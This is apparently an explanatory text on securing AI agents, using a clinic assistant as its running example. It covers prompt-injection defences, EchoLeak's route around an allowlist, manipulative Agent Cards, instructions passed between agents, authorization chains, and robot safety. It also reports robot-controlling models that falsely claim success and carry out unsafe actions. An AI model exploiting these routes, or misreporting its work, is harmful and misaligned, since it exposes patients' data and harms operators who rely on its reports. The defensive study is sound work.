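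#### Tracking tainted data

The host can label data and keep the labels attached as the data moves. In the clinic, it would label an email from outside "untrusted" and the calendar "private". Anything the assistant derives from several inputs gets all of their labels, so a reply based on the email and the calendar is both untrusted and private. Before each call, the host checks the labels against a rule, such as one that stops send_email from sending private data to an address outside the clinic. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes Fides, a system of this kind built by Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft.

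Software can't determine which parts of the input a model used to write a sentence, so it has to give the sentence the labels of everything the model has read. After the assistant has read one outside email and one page of the calendar, all its later output counts as untrusted and private, and a strict rule would block even a harmless thank-you note. Fides reduces this problem by hiding some data from the model until the model needs it.

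#### Separating the planner from the reader

Another solution is to use two models. One plans the work and never sees untrusted text, while the other reads untrusted text and can't call tools. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

Suppose the nurse asks the assistant to find the glove supplier's new contact address in the inbox and send a standard enquiry there. The planning model receives only her request and writes a three-step program: fetch the supplier's latest email, extract an address from it, and send the enquiry to that address. The reading model extracts the address and returns it. If the email also contains a request for the patient calendar, that request has no effect, because the program has no step that opens the calendar and the reading model cannot add one.

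The separation protects the choice of steps, but the email could still supply a false address. CaMeL therefore tracks where each value came from, and a rule can require the nurse's approval before the assistant sends anything to an address taken from an email.

This design can't easily handle tasks in which the content determines the steps. For example, if the task is "Do whatever the head doctor's email asks", the planner can't plan the steps until somebody has read the email. Someone also has to write the rules and keep approval prompts rare enough that people still read them.

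#### Barring combinations

A host can also block dangerous combinations of tools. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, is a broader version of the trifecta. Under this rule, an agent without human supervision should have at most two of these three properties in a session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with outsiders. The clinic's assistant could therefore read the inbox and the calendar in one session, but would then need a person's approval to use send_email.

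The rule is simple enough to enforce in software, but it depends on what counts as a session. If the assistant writes notes today and reads them tomorrow, an instruction from today's email could reach a new session that has access to the calendar but not the inbox. Stored notes therefore need to keep the labels of the data they came from.

#### Limiting the network

Network limits restrict where data can go, regardless of the model's output. The clinic could restrict send_email to addresses in its supplier list and stop the host from loading images from URLs the model has written. Fewer people could then receive stolen data, but a listed supplier could still be the attacker.

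The EchoLeak attack got around the list of approved sites on Copilot's page by going through an approved site that forwarded requests elsewhere. One site like this can defeat the whole list, so whoever writes the list has to know what each site will do with a request, as well as who owns it.

#### What the defences cost

Researchers often measure these defences with AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024. It has 97 tasks in settings such as email and banking, and 629 tests that include an attack. The table gives results for three defences.

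| Defence | Effect on attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Injection detector, with GPT-4o | Success falls from about half to 8% | Falls from 69% to 41% |
| Removing tools the task doesn't need, with GPT-4o | Success falls from about half to 7% | Rises slightly, from 69% to about 73% |
| CaMeL | Blocks attacks that its rules cover | 77%, compared with 84% undefended |

The detector reduced the number of completed tasks because it raised so many false alarms, though newer detectors probably do better. With tool removal, the model chose the tools for a task before it read any outside text. This did not reduce the number of completed tasks, perhaps because the model had fewer tools to mix up. But it could not have helped in 17% of the tests, where the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. The nurse's request for an address is an example, since it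 needs both read_inbox and send_email.

CaMeL's seven-point loss is modest given that it provides a guarantee, though it also used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. The guarantee covers only what the rules describe, so if an email contains a false delivery date, CaMeL will still pass it on.

All three results are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and the attacks in AgentDojo are weak compared with Shade's. Newer models would probably resist more of those attacks without any defence. The guarantee in CaMeL should remain valid for longer than the percentages, because it does not depend on how persuasive the attacker is.

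### Better training or hard limits

Some developers expect training to reduce prompt injection to a minor risk. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained through self-play to attack other models, so that the company can find and fix weaknesses before a wider release. Common robustness tests had become too easy for OpenAI's latest models. In July, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

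In February, attackers with 200 attempts at Opus 4.6 on a screen broke 78.6% of scenarios. In September, Shade broke two of 14 scenarios against Fable 5.1 on a screen, succeeding in two of 2,800 attempts. The tests may have changed in between, but this is a large improvement in seven months. Unlike rules, training can also help a model recognise a suspicious request that nobody thought to prohibit, and it doesn't stop the model from doing legitimate work.

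The case for hard limits begins with Anthropic's Opus 5 results, published about five weeks after Cherny's remark. The stronger Shade succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in 12 published defences. The researchers adapted their attacks to these defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero for the majority. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, warns in iAfrica's report that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for real instructions. Willison argues that stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade in security because an attacker keeps looking for the other 5%.

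This is a strong argument against relying on training alone, but it doesn't show that only hard limits work. EchoLeak got through a badly configured hard limit. Hard limits also don't prevent harmful actions that the rules allow, and users may switch off limits that stop an agent from completing its tasks. Companies already accept some risk of this kind from employees, who also fall for fraudulent emails.

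How much protection an agent needs depends on how much harm a single successful attack could do. If the assistant only sorts the clinic's mail into folders, a well-trained model is probably enough, because a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse. A leaked patient calendar can't be recalled. If each hostile message has a 0.1% chance of causing that leak, 200 messages have an 18% chance of causing it at least once, which would be unacceptable. In that case the clinic should have a limit that holds even when the model fails, and should also use a well-trained model so that the limit is rarely needed.

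Such a limit can be easy to add. The assistant reads the calendar only to estimate demand, so it needs the number of appointments, not the patients' names. A small conventional program could count next week's appointments and pass on the total. An attacker who injected instructions through an email could then obtain at most that number from the calendar. The assistant would still have both read_inbox and send_email, so the clinic could require a nurse to approve any message to a new address before it is sent.

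## Connections between AI agents

The clinic's host can enforce limits on the tools it calls, but the supplier's sales agent runs on another company's computers. The clinic controls only what its assistant sends to that agent and what its own systems do with the replies.

Another agent usually differs from a tool in four ways. It interprets a request instead of matching it to a fixed operation, it may refuse or bargain, it may call other agents, and it may serve a different principal, in this case the supplier. Interpretation is the most important difference, because an ordinary ordering program also rejects some orders, calls a delivery company's system and belongs to the supplier, but it does so under rules a developer wrote. An agent's refusals, prices and choice of whom to call depend on how a model interprets the message, so the same request can have different results on different days.

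Some connections are hard to classify because a tool can become an agent without any change to its interface. Suppose the supplier rebuilds place_order so that a language model reads each order and decides how to fill it. The tool's name, description and input schema stay the same, so the clinic's host can't detect the change. But if the schema has a field for a delivery note, the model now reads text that used to go straight onto a label. It might substitute another brand because of the note, or follow an instruction hidden in it.

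Conversely, some sub-agents can, for most purposes, be treated as tools. The assistant might start a sub-agent whose only job is to turn "medium gloves" into a product code. This sub-agent contains a model, but it has no tools, works for the clinic and can return only a code from the catalogue. The host can check that code as it would check any tool's result.

Checking for each of the four features is therefore better than relying on the word "agent". A system's results are harder to predict if it interprets what it receives, its possible effects extend further if it calls other systems, and a conflict of interest arises if it acts for a different principal. The supplier's sales agent has all four features.

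### How A2A works

Google released the A2A protocol in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026. In August, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026). In *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) warns that almost everything in the 2025 guides, including his own, is now wrong at the level of individual fields.

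An exchange begins with discovery. The supplier publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes its agent, at a fixed path on its website. The clinic's host can fetch the card from there, find it in a registry or have it configured in advance. A card for the sales agent could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Sales agent",
  "description": "Quotes prices and takes orders for medical supplies.",
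  "version": "1.4.0",
  "provider": {
    "organization": "Example Supplies",
    "url": "https://supplier.example"
  },
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "https://supplier.example/a2a",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true, "pushNotifications": false },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
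  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "quote",
      "name": "Quotation",
      "description": "Gives prices and delivery dates.",
      "tags": ["prices"],
      "examples": ["What do 20 boxes of gloves cost?"]
    }
  ]
}
```

Every top-level field in this example is mandatory except `provider`. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) counts 14 fields in all. The other optional fields are for documentation, an icon, login methods, login requirements and digital signatures. The host uses the first interface in the list that it supports.

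The assistant then sends a message, which can contain text, files, web addresses or structured data. The sales agent may reply with another message. For longer work, it creates a task with its own number. A task is `SUBMITTED` or `WORKING` while it is active, and `INPUT_REQUIRED` or `AUTH_REQUIRED` while it waits for the clinic. It ends as `COMPLETED`, `FAILED`, `CANCELED` or `REJECTED`. The `REJECTED` state lets an agent formally refuse a task. The task's output, such as a quotation, is called an artifact. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) points out that later agents may use or relay an artifact, so an error in a quotation can spread beyond the company that requested it.

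The state shows only what the supplier's agent has reported, so `COMPLETED` does not prove that anyone packed the gloves. If the agent replies with a plain message instead of creating a task, the clinic has no task number to follow up.

A2A has no message types specifically for bargaining. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) reports that IBM's rival protocol, ACP, had separate message types for proposing, accepting, rejecting and countering. ACP merged into A2A in August 2025, but Kang and Diponegoro found no such structured exchange in A2A 1.0.1. If the sales agent replies "€116 for 20 boxes if you order today", a program cannot tell from the message's format whether the supplier is bound by that price. Two companies that want a structured format for offers have to agree on one themselves.

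### What an Agent Card leaves out

The Agentic AI Foundation calls the Agent Card a contract for starting an interaction, and the term fits the card's technical fields. For example, if a card does not list support for push notifications, the agent must answer a request for them with a specific error. The skill descriptions are more like the hints MCP uses for tools, because A2A does not enforce them.

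A card also has no dedicated field for several things that a buyer would want to know:

- **Whom the agent serves.** The `provider` field names the organization that publishes the agent, but not whose interests it pursues. A comparison agent that earns commission from one supplier can have the same card as a neutral one.
- **Its limits.** The clinic cannot look up the largest discount the agent may grant, or which promises need a person's approval.
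- **Its record.** The card contains no count of wrong deliveries, broken agreements or security incidents.
- **Its helpers.** A2A deliberately treats the other agent as opaque, so its model, tools and subcontractors stay hidden.

A supplier could include any of this in the description, but the clinic could not verify it. Registries do not necessarily verify it either. Kang and Diponegoro examined Amazon's AgentCore, whose registry stores Agent Cards and controls access to agents, and found no reputation scores or verification of capabilities. ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, has a reputation registry where users can post and withdraw ratings. Ratings would help, although an agent's owner could try to inflate them with fake customers.

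Signing a card is optional. A signature proves who published the card and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its claims are true. *A2ABreak* (2026) describes the card as self-asserted and the only basis for trust in everything that follows.

Because a model reads the card's text when it chooses an agent, the text can manipulate that choice before the two agents exchange any messages. To check for this, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues searched 36.1 million web domains for cards. They found 310 valid ones, which suggests that most agents are private or reachable only through registries. Two reviewers labelled each card from its text alone and agreed on 96.8% of them. After resolving their disagreements, they classified 282 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein and included the claim that it "should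 be the top recommendation". This is a mild attack, and simple filters have trouble detecting it because it resembles ordinary advertising.

The researchers also had nine language models classify the same cards. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards but also flagged 14 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged 45.7% of the harmless cards. On 260 artificial cards that covered ten kinds of manipulation, individual models caught between 25.8% and 92.3%. A company that screens cards this way therefore needs to test its chosen model first. The screening cannot show how an agent behaves after the first message, because the reviewers and models worked only from the cards.

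### Which agent is calling, and for whom

When a message arrives, the supplier has to establish which agent sent it, whom that agent acts for and how much authority it still has. Identifying the sender is often hard, because most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed do not disclose by default that they are AI.

A digital signature can identify the sender. RFC 9421, an internet standard from February 2024, defines how to sign a web request. The sender selects parts of the request and signs them with a private key, and the recipient checks the signature with the matching public key. One of the added headers lists what the signature covers:

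```
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path" "content-digest");
  created=1796461200;expires=1796461260;keyid="clinic-assistant-1"
```

This signature covers the type of request, the destination and a digest of the message body, and it is valid for one minute. Without the digest, someone between the two companies could change 20 boxes to 200 and the signature would still verify. The supplier also needs a reliable way to learn that the key belongs to the clinic. Even then, a signature, like an OAuth token, cannot show that a nurse wanted the order.

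OAuth's Token Exchange extension can show whom an agent is acting for. A service exchanges one token for another, and the new token can identify both the person and the agent. If it identifies only the person, the agent is impersonating them, and the supplier cannot tell the two apart.

The remaining authority is the hardest to convey, because it should shrink as work passes from one agent to the next. If Sᵢ is the set of actions that agent i may take, then every hand-over should satisfy:

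Sᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Sᵢ

The assistant can spend up to €500 per order, but it needs to pass on authority for only one €120 order. The supplier doesn't need to give the courier any authority to spend the clinic's money. Security researchers call this narrowing of authority "attenuation".

#### A test with four agents

In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) built a chain of this kind for a made-up medical reimbursement. A client's request passed through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. Each agent signed its own request. A separate record of what the patient's side had authorized, including the maximum amount, travelled along the whole chain.

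The researchers tried 15 attacks, such as impersonating a sender, replaying an old request or changing the amount, and the checks stopped 14. In the remaining attack, a test of one component, the researchers expanded the hospital's authority to include approving reimbursements. The software checked that the right agents appeared in the right order but did not compare what each was allowed to do, so it missed this violation of the rule above.

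In a second, more worrying experiment, the hospital's agent, a legitimate member of the chain, raised the maximum from €120 to €9,000, and the altered request passed every check. The participants shared the secret key that protected the record, so anyone who could check the record could also produce a new one. The insurer could not tell the patient's version from the hospital's.

The obvious remedy is for the originator to sign the record with a private key that nobody else holds. Another is a credential that lets each holder add restrictions but lets nobody remove them. Macaroons, a 2014 design, work this way. All the checks together typically took about 5 milliseconds, not counting network delays, so speed is not a serious obstacle.

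The set-up was much simpler than a real market. All four agents ran on one computer, knew the route in advance and used keys the researchers had installed. The test covered the cryptography but not whether a model would flag €9,000 as an odd sum. But the weakness in the shared key comes from the design, so a more realistic test would not remove it.

#### Proposed credentials

Several groups have proposed identifiers and credentials for agents. Donno and colleagues compared some of them.

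| Proposal | Authenticates each request | Traces authority to its origin | Narrows authority at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA | Yes | No | No |
| HDP | No | Yes | Left to the application |
| Agent Identity Protocol | With a signed token | Yes | Yes |
| Agent Passport System | With evidence tied to the action | Yes | Yes |

The last two come closest to what the clinic would need. Both are 2026 drafts submitted to the internet's main standards body, and neither is a standard. The Agent Passport System also has no settled way to work with A2A. For now, two companies that want verifiable delegation have to agree on a method privately.

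### One order, three companies

Suppose the nurse asks for 20 boxes of medium gloves by Thursday. The gloves cost €120, and the order passes through three agents.

| Hand-over | Message | What the recipient cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse to assistant | "20 boxes of medium gloves by Thursday" | Whether she would pay extra for speed |
| Assistant to supplier's agent | "20 boxes, must arrive by Thursday" | Whether "must" came from the nurse |
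| Supplier's agent to courier's agent | "Express delivery Thursday, customer pays €45" | Whether the clinic agreed to pay |

The gloves arrive on time, with a bill for €165, including a €45 surcharge that nobody at the clinic decided to pay. Each step that led to it is defensible alone: the assistant turned a preference into a requirement, the supplier's agent treated the requirement as consent to a surcharge, and the courier's agent followed its instructions.

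Perfect signatures would show who sent each message, but they would not settle the dispute, which is about what the messages meant. The records are also scattered, so the clinic can look up its own task with the supplier but not the supplier's task with the courier. An A2A extension called Traceability can link the two tasks with a common number, but Kang and Diponegoro note that it does not provide logs that reveal tampering. The protocol also does not settle who is liable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that A2A leaves the legal relationship between the organisations outside the protocol and cannot attach obligations to the legal person behind each agent.

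The companies therefore have to agree in a contract who is responsible before the first order. The clinic can also prevent this dispute by having its host add a maximum total price, including delivery, to every order. The supplier's agent would then have to ask before booking the express service.

#### Whether trust carries over

The clinic never chose the courier. If it trusts the courier only because it trusts the supplier and the supplier trusts the courier, that trust could be misplaced for several reasons.

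Trust is specific to a task, so the supplier's trust in the courier to move parcels is no reason to let the courier's agent see patient data. The supplier may also accept a lower standard than the clinic would. If two parcels in a hundred arrive late, refunds may cost the supplier less than a better courier, but a clinic without gloves has to cancel appointments. And the clinic may trust the supplier's own work without trusting its judgement of other companies, because a good glove manufacturer can be careless about which agents it connects to.

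Yet people rely on strangers' subcontractors every day, and it usually works. People buying shoes rarely investigate the shop's courier, because the shop has to replace a lost parcel. The inference is therefore reasonable where A must make good any harm that B causes and money can repair the harm. It is unreasonable for a leak of medical data, or where nobody has agreed who pays. In the reimbursement experiment, the insurer's agent in effect trusted the patient's limit because the hospital's agent had passed it on, and it would have accepted a limit 75 times too high.

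### Instructions that pass from one agent to the next

*Protocol Pivoting* (May 2026), by the independent security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, describes attacks that exploit this kind of inherited trust. An attacker gets in through one protocol and uses the trust between systems to reach something accessible only through another. Mohiuddin drew attention to these attacks again in October 2026.

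An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* ("AI agents can pass each other malicious commands through MCP"), describes how this happens. One agent reads a malicious instruction in a document or task and passes it to a second agent as ordinary work. The second agent trusts requests from inside the company, so it carries out a command that it might have refused from an outsider. In some scenarios, the command makes a server send requests to internal systems that the attacker could not reach directly.

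That last step is called server-side request forgery, and Padilla's scan had found the same weakness in a document-processing server. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang fixed it after Mohiuddin contacted them. The flaw in Google's database tool had a severity of 8.0 out of 10. JPMorgan had adapted its server from an Amazon project and introduced the flaw itself, since the original never fetched addresses supplied by the caller. According to Mohiuddin, five US federal government servers still had open findings.

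The five repairs support Mohiuddin's prediction that teams with no common code or owner would make the same mistake. They are weaker evidence for the rest of his argument. They prove that servers fetched addresses without checking them, which is dangerous whether the address comes from one agent, a chain of agents or a person. They do not show how often a real agent would pass along a malicious instruction.

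Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. He is right about how the attack begins, since nothing would reach the second agent if the first did not mistake the text for an instruction. Every defence against prompt injection also helps against protocol pivoting.

But the second agent is in a different position from the target of an ordinary injection. It receives the instruction as an authenticated request from another agent, and it is designed to follow such requests. A filter that inspects only outside content would not examine the request, and the hand-over has removed the key fact that the text came from an outside source. The new name is useful if it leads developers to preserve that fact. The "untrusted" label that a host puts on outside text should also travel with messages to other agents, and the receiving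 agent should apply the same rules as if the text had come directly from the outside source. This is feasible inside one company, but between companies the recipient has to rely on the sender's labels.

### Experiments with groups of agents

Agents can also harm one another's work without an attacker. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, December 2025) compared single agents with four ways of organising a team, using models from three families and four sets of tasks. It covered 180 combinations and gave every arrangement the same tools and computing budget. Agents that worked side by side without checking one another scored 17.2 on the paper's index of error amplification, while teams with a central coordinator scored 4.4. Coordination raised performance by 80.9% on financial analysis, where the agents could divide the work. But every kind of team did worse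 than a single agent, by 39% to 70%, on planning tasks in which each step depended on the last.

The agents in these teams all worked for the same user, so the results apply better to an assistant and its sub-agents than to a clinic and its supplier. However, an order that passes from agent to agent is a sequence of dependent steps, and the teams did worst on that type of task. The clinic's host can act as the coordinator for the part it has access to by comparing the supplier's confirmation with the nurse's request.

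*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, October 2025) studied agents with opposing interests in a simulated market, where some agents bought for customers and others sold for competing businesses. The strongest models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but only when the search for sellers worked perfectly, and results worsened as the number of options grew. All the models tended strongly to accept the first offer they received. Replying quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times as large an advantage as offering better quality.

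This market is closer to the clinic's situation, because buyer and seller have different principals. But it lacked much of what keeps real suppliers honest, such as repeat business, contracts and courts. The models are also more than a year old now, and the preference for the first offer may have weakened since. A clinic that compares suppliers does not have to rely on that, because its host can hold all quotations until a deadline and then give them to the model together, in random order.

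## Connections to physical equipment

A physical effect is a side effect that changes something outside the computers, such as an object's temperature, position or chemical state. For example, the assistant can ruin the clinic's vaccines by setting the wrong temperature with set_fridge_temperature.

Physical effects are often harder to undo than software effects. A host can usually restore a deleted file from a backup, but a vaccine ruined by freezing can't be recovered. According to the *Vaccine Storage and Handling Toolkit* (2026) from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a single exposure to 0 °C or colder can completely destroy a refrigerated vaccine's potency. Some software effects can't be undone either, such as the leak of a patient calendar.

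Timing also matters more with physical equipment than with a database, because a machine may keep cooling, moving or holding a weight until the model's next request. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a physical robot with two arms. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, reasoned so slowly that the arms sometimes stayed in strained positions until one overheated.

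Sensor readings can also be misleading. When the robot's gripper pinched the thin wall of a bowl, it gave the same reading as when it had closed on nothing. The only reliable check was to try lifting the bowl. A machine can also injure people nearby who aren't using the AI system.

How much of this applies depends on what the model controls:

| Connection | Example | What stands between the model and the effect |
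|---|---|---|
| Advice to an operator | The assistant warns a nurse that the refrigerator is getting warm | A person who decides whether to act |
| Changed set point | The assistant sends a new target temperature | A controller that measures the temperature and switches the compressor |
| Direct control of motion | A model chooses each position of a robot arm | Only the limits in the arm's own software and hardware |

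A set point is the target value that a controller is meant to maintain. If the model sends a set point, the controller makes the second-by-second adjustments, but a good controller will reach the target just as reliably when the target is wrong.

### A refrigerator that reads Fahrenheit

Suppose the assistant means 5 °C and sends the number 5, but the refrigerator's controller reads it as Fahrenheit:

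(5 − 32) × 5/9 = −15

The controller is now set to −15 °C (5 °F). The assistant correctly chose 5 °C, which CDC recommends as the midpoint of the 2 to 8 °C range for vaccine refrigerators. But 5 °F is a normal temperature for a vaccine freezer, so a controller built for both refrigerators and freezers is unlikely to reject it.

The clinic has little time to notice. If the vaccines start at 5 °C and cool exponentially toward the target, their temperature after t hours is:

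T(t) = −15 + 20 × e^(−t/τ)

Here τ depends on the refrigerator and how full it is. If we assume τ is 4 hours, the vaccines fall below the safe range after 39 minutes and reach 0 °C after 69. Even a refrigerator too weak to reach −15 °C could therefore destroy them. CDC advises staff to record the minimum and maximum temperature at the start of each workday, so they might not discover a mistake made on Friday evening until Monday, and the vaccines might still look normal.

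Six common checks differ in how well they handle this error.

| Check | How it could work here | Effect on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated units | The call contains "5 °C", and the controller's software converts it to 41 °F | Prevents it, if the conversion works |
| Allowed range | The controller accepts only 36 to 46 °F | Prevents it |
| Rate limit | The controller rejects any change of more than 2 °F at once | Prevents it, because going from 41 to 5 °F is a change of 36 |
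| Read-back | The host reads the measured temperature after the change | Reveals it, perhaps in time |
| Independent thermostat | A separate switch with its own sensor turns off the compressor at 2 °C | Prevents freezing, whatever the controller's target |
| Safe state on lost contact | The controller returns to 41 °F if the host stops responding | None, because the host is still responding |

Where a check is made can decide whether it works. The host also assumes Celsius, so if it compares the 5 with an allowed range of 2 to 8, the call passes. Reading back the target can also miss the error, because the controller may return only "5". Human approval can miss it too, because a nurse who sees "Set refrigerator to 5?" will probably approve it. All three checks share the assistant's mistake, so they don't provide three independent layers of protection.

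A rate limit can also slow a change instead of rejecting it. At 1 °C per hour, the refrigerator would take five hours to cool from 5 °C to freezing, which gives someone more time to respond to an alarm.

The independent thermostat is the strongest of the six because it doesn't depend on the message. It would also work if the controller broke or if prompt injection had caused the command. It needs its own sensor, and somebody has to test it. For the read-back, the clinic can use a digital data logger, a separate device that records the temperature at regular intervals. CDC recommends one in every storage unit, with a measurement uncertainty of no more than half a degree Celsius. It also points out that most thermostats show levels of coldness instead of temperatures, so the clinic can't confirm the temperature from the dial.

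The safe state that a machine enters when it loses contact with the host protects against a different failure, such as the host crashing after making what was meant to be a brief change to the target. The right safe state depends on the machine. A refrigerator has to keep cooling, whereas a robot arm should usually stop, though perhaps not while it is holding something heavy over a person.

### Interface control documents

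Systems engineers write down such details in an interface control document (ICD), which specifies what passes between two systems and under what conditions. IEEE's *Interface Management* lists the typical contents: signal formats, communication protocols, mechanical tolerances, electrical characteristics and timing limits. According to slides by the systems engineering society INCOSE (2016), both sides have to know the characteristics of each system at the interface, what crosses it, and the medium before they can write an ICD. In the clinic, the systems are the host and the controller, a temperature crosses between them, and the medium is the network.

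The main difference between an ICD and an MCP tool description is that both sides of the interface have to agree to an ICD, while the author of an MCP server can write a tool description without consulting anyone who will use it. *Interface Management*, a chapter of NASA's systems engineering handbook, requires unanimous approval where an interface needs approval from all sides.

An interface control document (ICD) for the refrigerator would specify whether the temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit, but someone would still have to check that both programs follow it.

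#### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, launched in December 1998 to study the weather on Mars, because nobody made that check. On the way, the spacecraft regularly fired small thrusters to take excess spin off its reaction wheels, the flywheels that controlled its orientation. Each firing also pushed it slightly off its path. Software on the ground calculated the size of each push and wrote it to a file for the navigators.

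NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) found that the interface specification required newton-seconds, but the software wrote pound-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' calculations underestimated the effect of each thruster firing by that factor. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected.

The orbiter was supposed to pass 226 km above Mars on its first approach in September 1999. In the last week, the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and about an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 km. With the correct units, the altitude was 57 km, below the 80 km that engineers considered the lowest the orbiter could survive.

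The specification was correct, and the team had several chances to discover the error. For the first four months, the navigators could not use the files because of format errors and other mistakes. Engineers fixed those, but the wrong unit remained because a number in the wrong unit still fits the format, just as a 5 satisfies the refrigerator's input schema. Within about a week of receiving usable files in April 1999, the navigators could tell that something was wrong with the numbers. But their tracking measured motion along the line between Earth and the spacecraft, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line, so the tracking captured little of their effect.

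The orbiter itself also calculated the effect of each firing, in the correct units, and sent the results to Earth. Nobody used this read-back, and the navigators did not know it existed until long after launch. The board said that comparing it with the tracking data early on might have exposed the error.

The board found that the specification was "developed but not properly used" and saw no sign of an end-to-end test. In a later safety message, NASA (2009) faults both the programmers and the testers for this. The board also found that the navigation team was understaffed, that communication was poor, and that people discussed an emergency course correction but never carried it out.

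The clinic can run an end-to-end test without risking vaccines while a new or repaired refrigerator is still empty. The refrigerator takes two to seven days to reach a stable temperature, and CDC recommends monitoring it before storing any vaccines there. During that time, the assistant can send a setpoint of 5 while staff watch a separate thermometer to see whether the refrigerator cools toward −15 °C (5 °F).

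### How well models operate robots

Most detailed measurements of language models controlling equipment come from tabletop robot arms. These results apply only partly to laboratory instruments, home heating and factory machinery, which often accept set points and are therefore more likely to fail the way the refrigerator does.

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra chose every movement of a simulated two-armed robot. The model completed 22.48% of 2,100 trials, a higher rate than any of the 40 specialised robot models on the benchmark's public leaderboard. GPT-5.5 completed 0.88% with the same interface.

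That interface had several checks that the refrigerator lacked. It stated its units, rejected values outside a permitted range and reported how far the arm ended up from the requested position. But a target within the range can still drive the gripper into an obstacle. The researchers halted their tests on physical robots because Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe actions, some of which damaged hardware, though nobody was hurt. Of the 33 physical trials they kept, one was a full success.

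One of their smaller experiments resembles the Fahrenheit error. The researchers reversed the sign of every coordinate in eight pickup tasks that Astra had already solved, without explaining the change. Astra still solved four. In one of those, it detected from the robot's wrist camera that it had confused forward and back. The permitted ranges in the tool description had also changed, which may have helped. Feedback can evidently help a model recover from misreading an interface, but it is hard to say how often from only eight tasks.

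Leet and colleagues gave nine models six tasks on their physical robot, with 20 trials per task. Every command passed through two guards. One kept it within the arms' operating limits, and the other capped how far an arm could move in a single action. The strongest models earned 45% to 48% of the available points on average, mostly for partial progress. Their low scores usually came from actions they couldn't undo, such as knocking an object off the table.

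The models' best scores doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. Leet and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jia and colleagues in which Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task set-ups, although it took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars. Low success rates could therefore soon be out of date, but a higher success rate does not by itself make a robot safe.

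#### Successful but unsafe

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the physical world, describes a benchmark that measures safety separately from task success. Robot models that completed over 90% of simulated tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18% to 28% of episodes. In a second set of simulated tasks, 38% to 56% of successful attempts broke at least one safety rule.

Models also report successes that didn't happen. In *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026), an agent that had to put bread in a toaster and press the lever reported success although the bread had not gone down. *From Language to Action* (2026) found similar false reports in simulation. A host should therefore get its read-back from a sensor, not from the model's report.

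Refusals are also a weak safeguard. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on a physical robot, giving each model four unsafe instructions 20 times each. Four of the models usually refused to stab a baby doll, but no model refused any of the other three instructions more than once in 20 trials. One was to put a lithium power bank into a pot of water, and the other two involved a toaster and a can of compressed air on a burner. These figures don't show how often the robot succeeded in carrying out the instructions.

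Limits on force, speed and position would not prevent these hazards, because the hazards depend on what the objects are. For example, an arm can lower a phone into a bowl of water gently and without hitting anything. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of such cases, with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical robot. Some tasks were dangerous from the start, while others became dangerous midway, as when a cat jumped into the basket where the robot was about to put a dumbbell. Across six leading models, the share of runs with actual or potential harm ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%. Carrying a knife over someone's hand counted as potential harm even if nothing fell.

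The researchers then added three gates where a second model reviews the task, each action and each operation that may be irreversible, such as opening the gripper. This model looks at the camera images and gives a safety score between 0 and 1, and the software blocks anything that doesn't score above a threshold. An ordinary language model took about 20 seconds per review, and a task needed ten or more reviews, so the researchers used faster models that return only a score or a choice.

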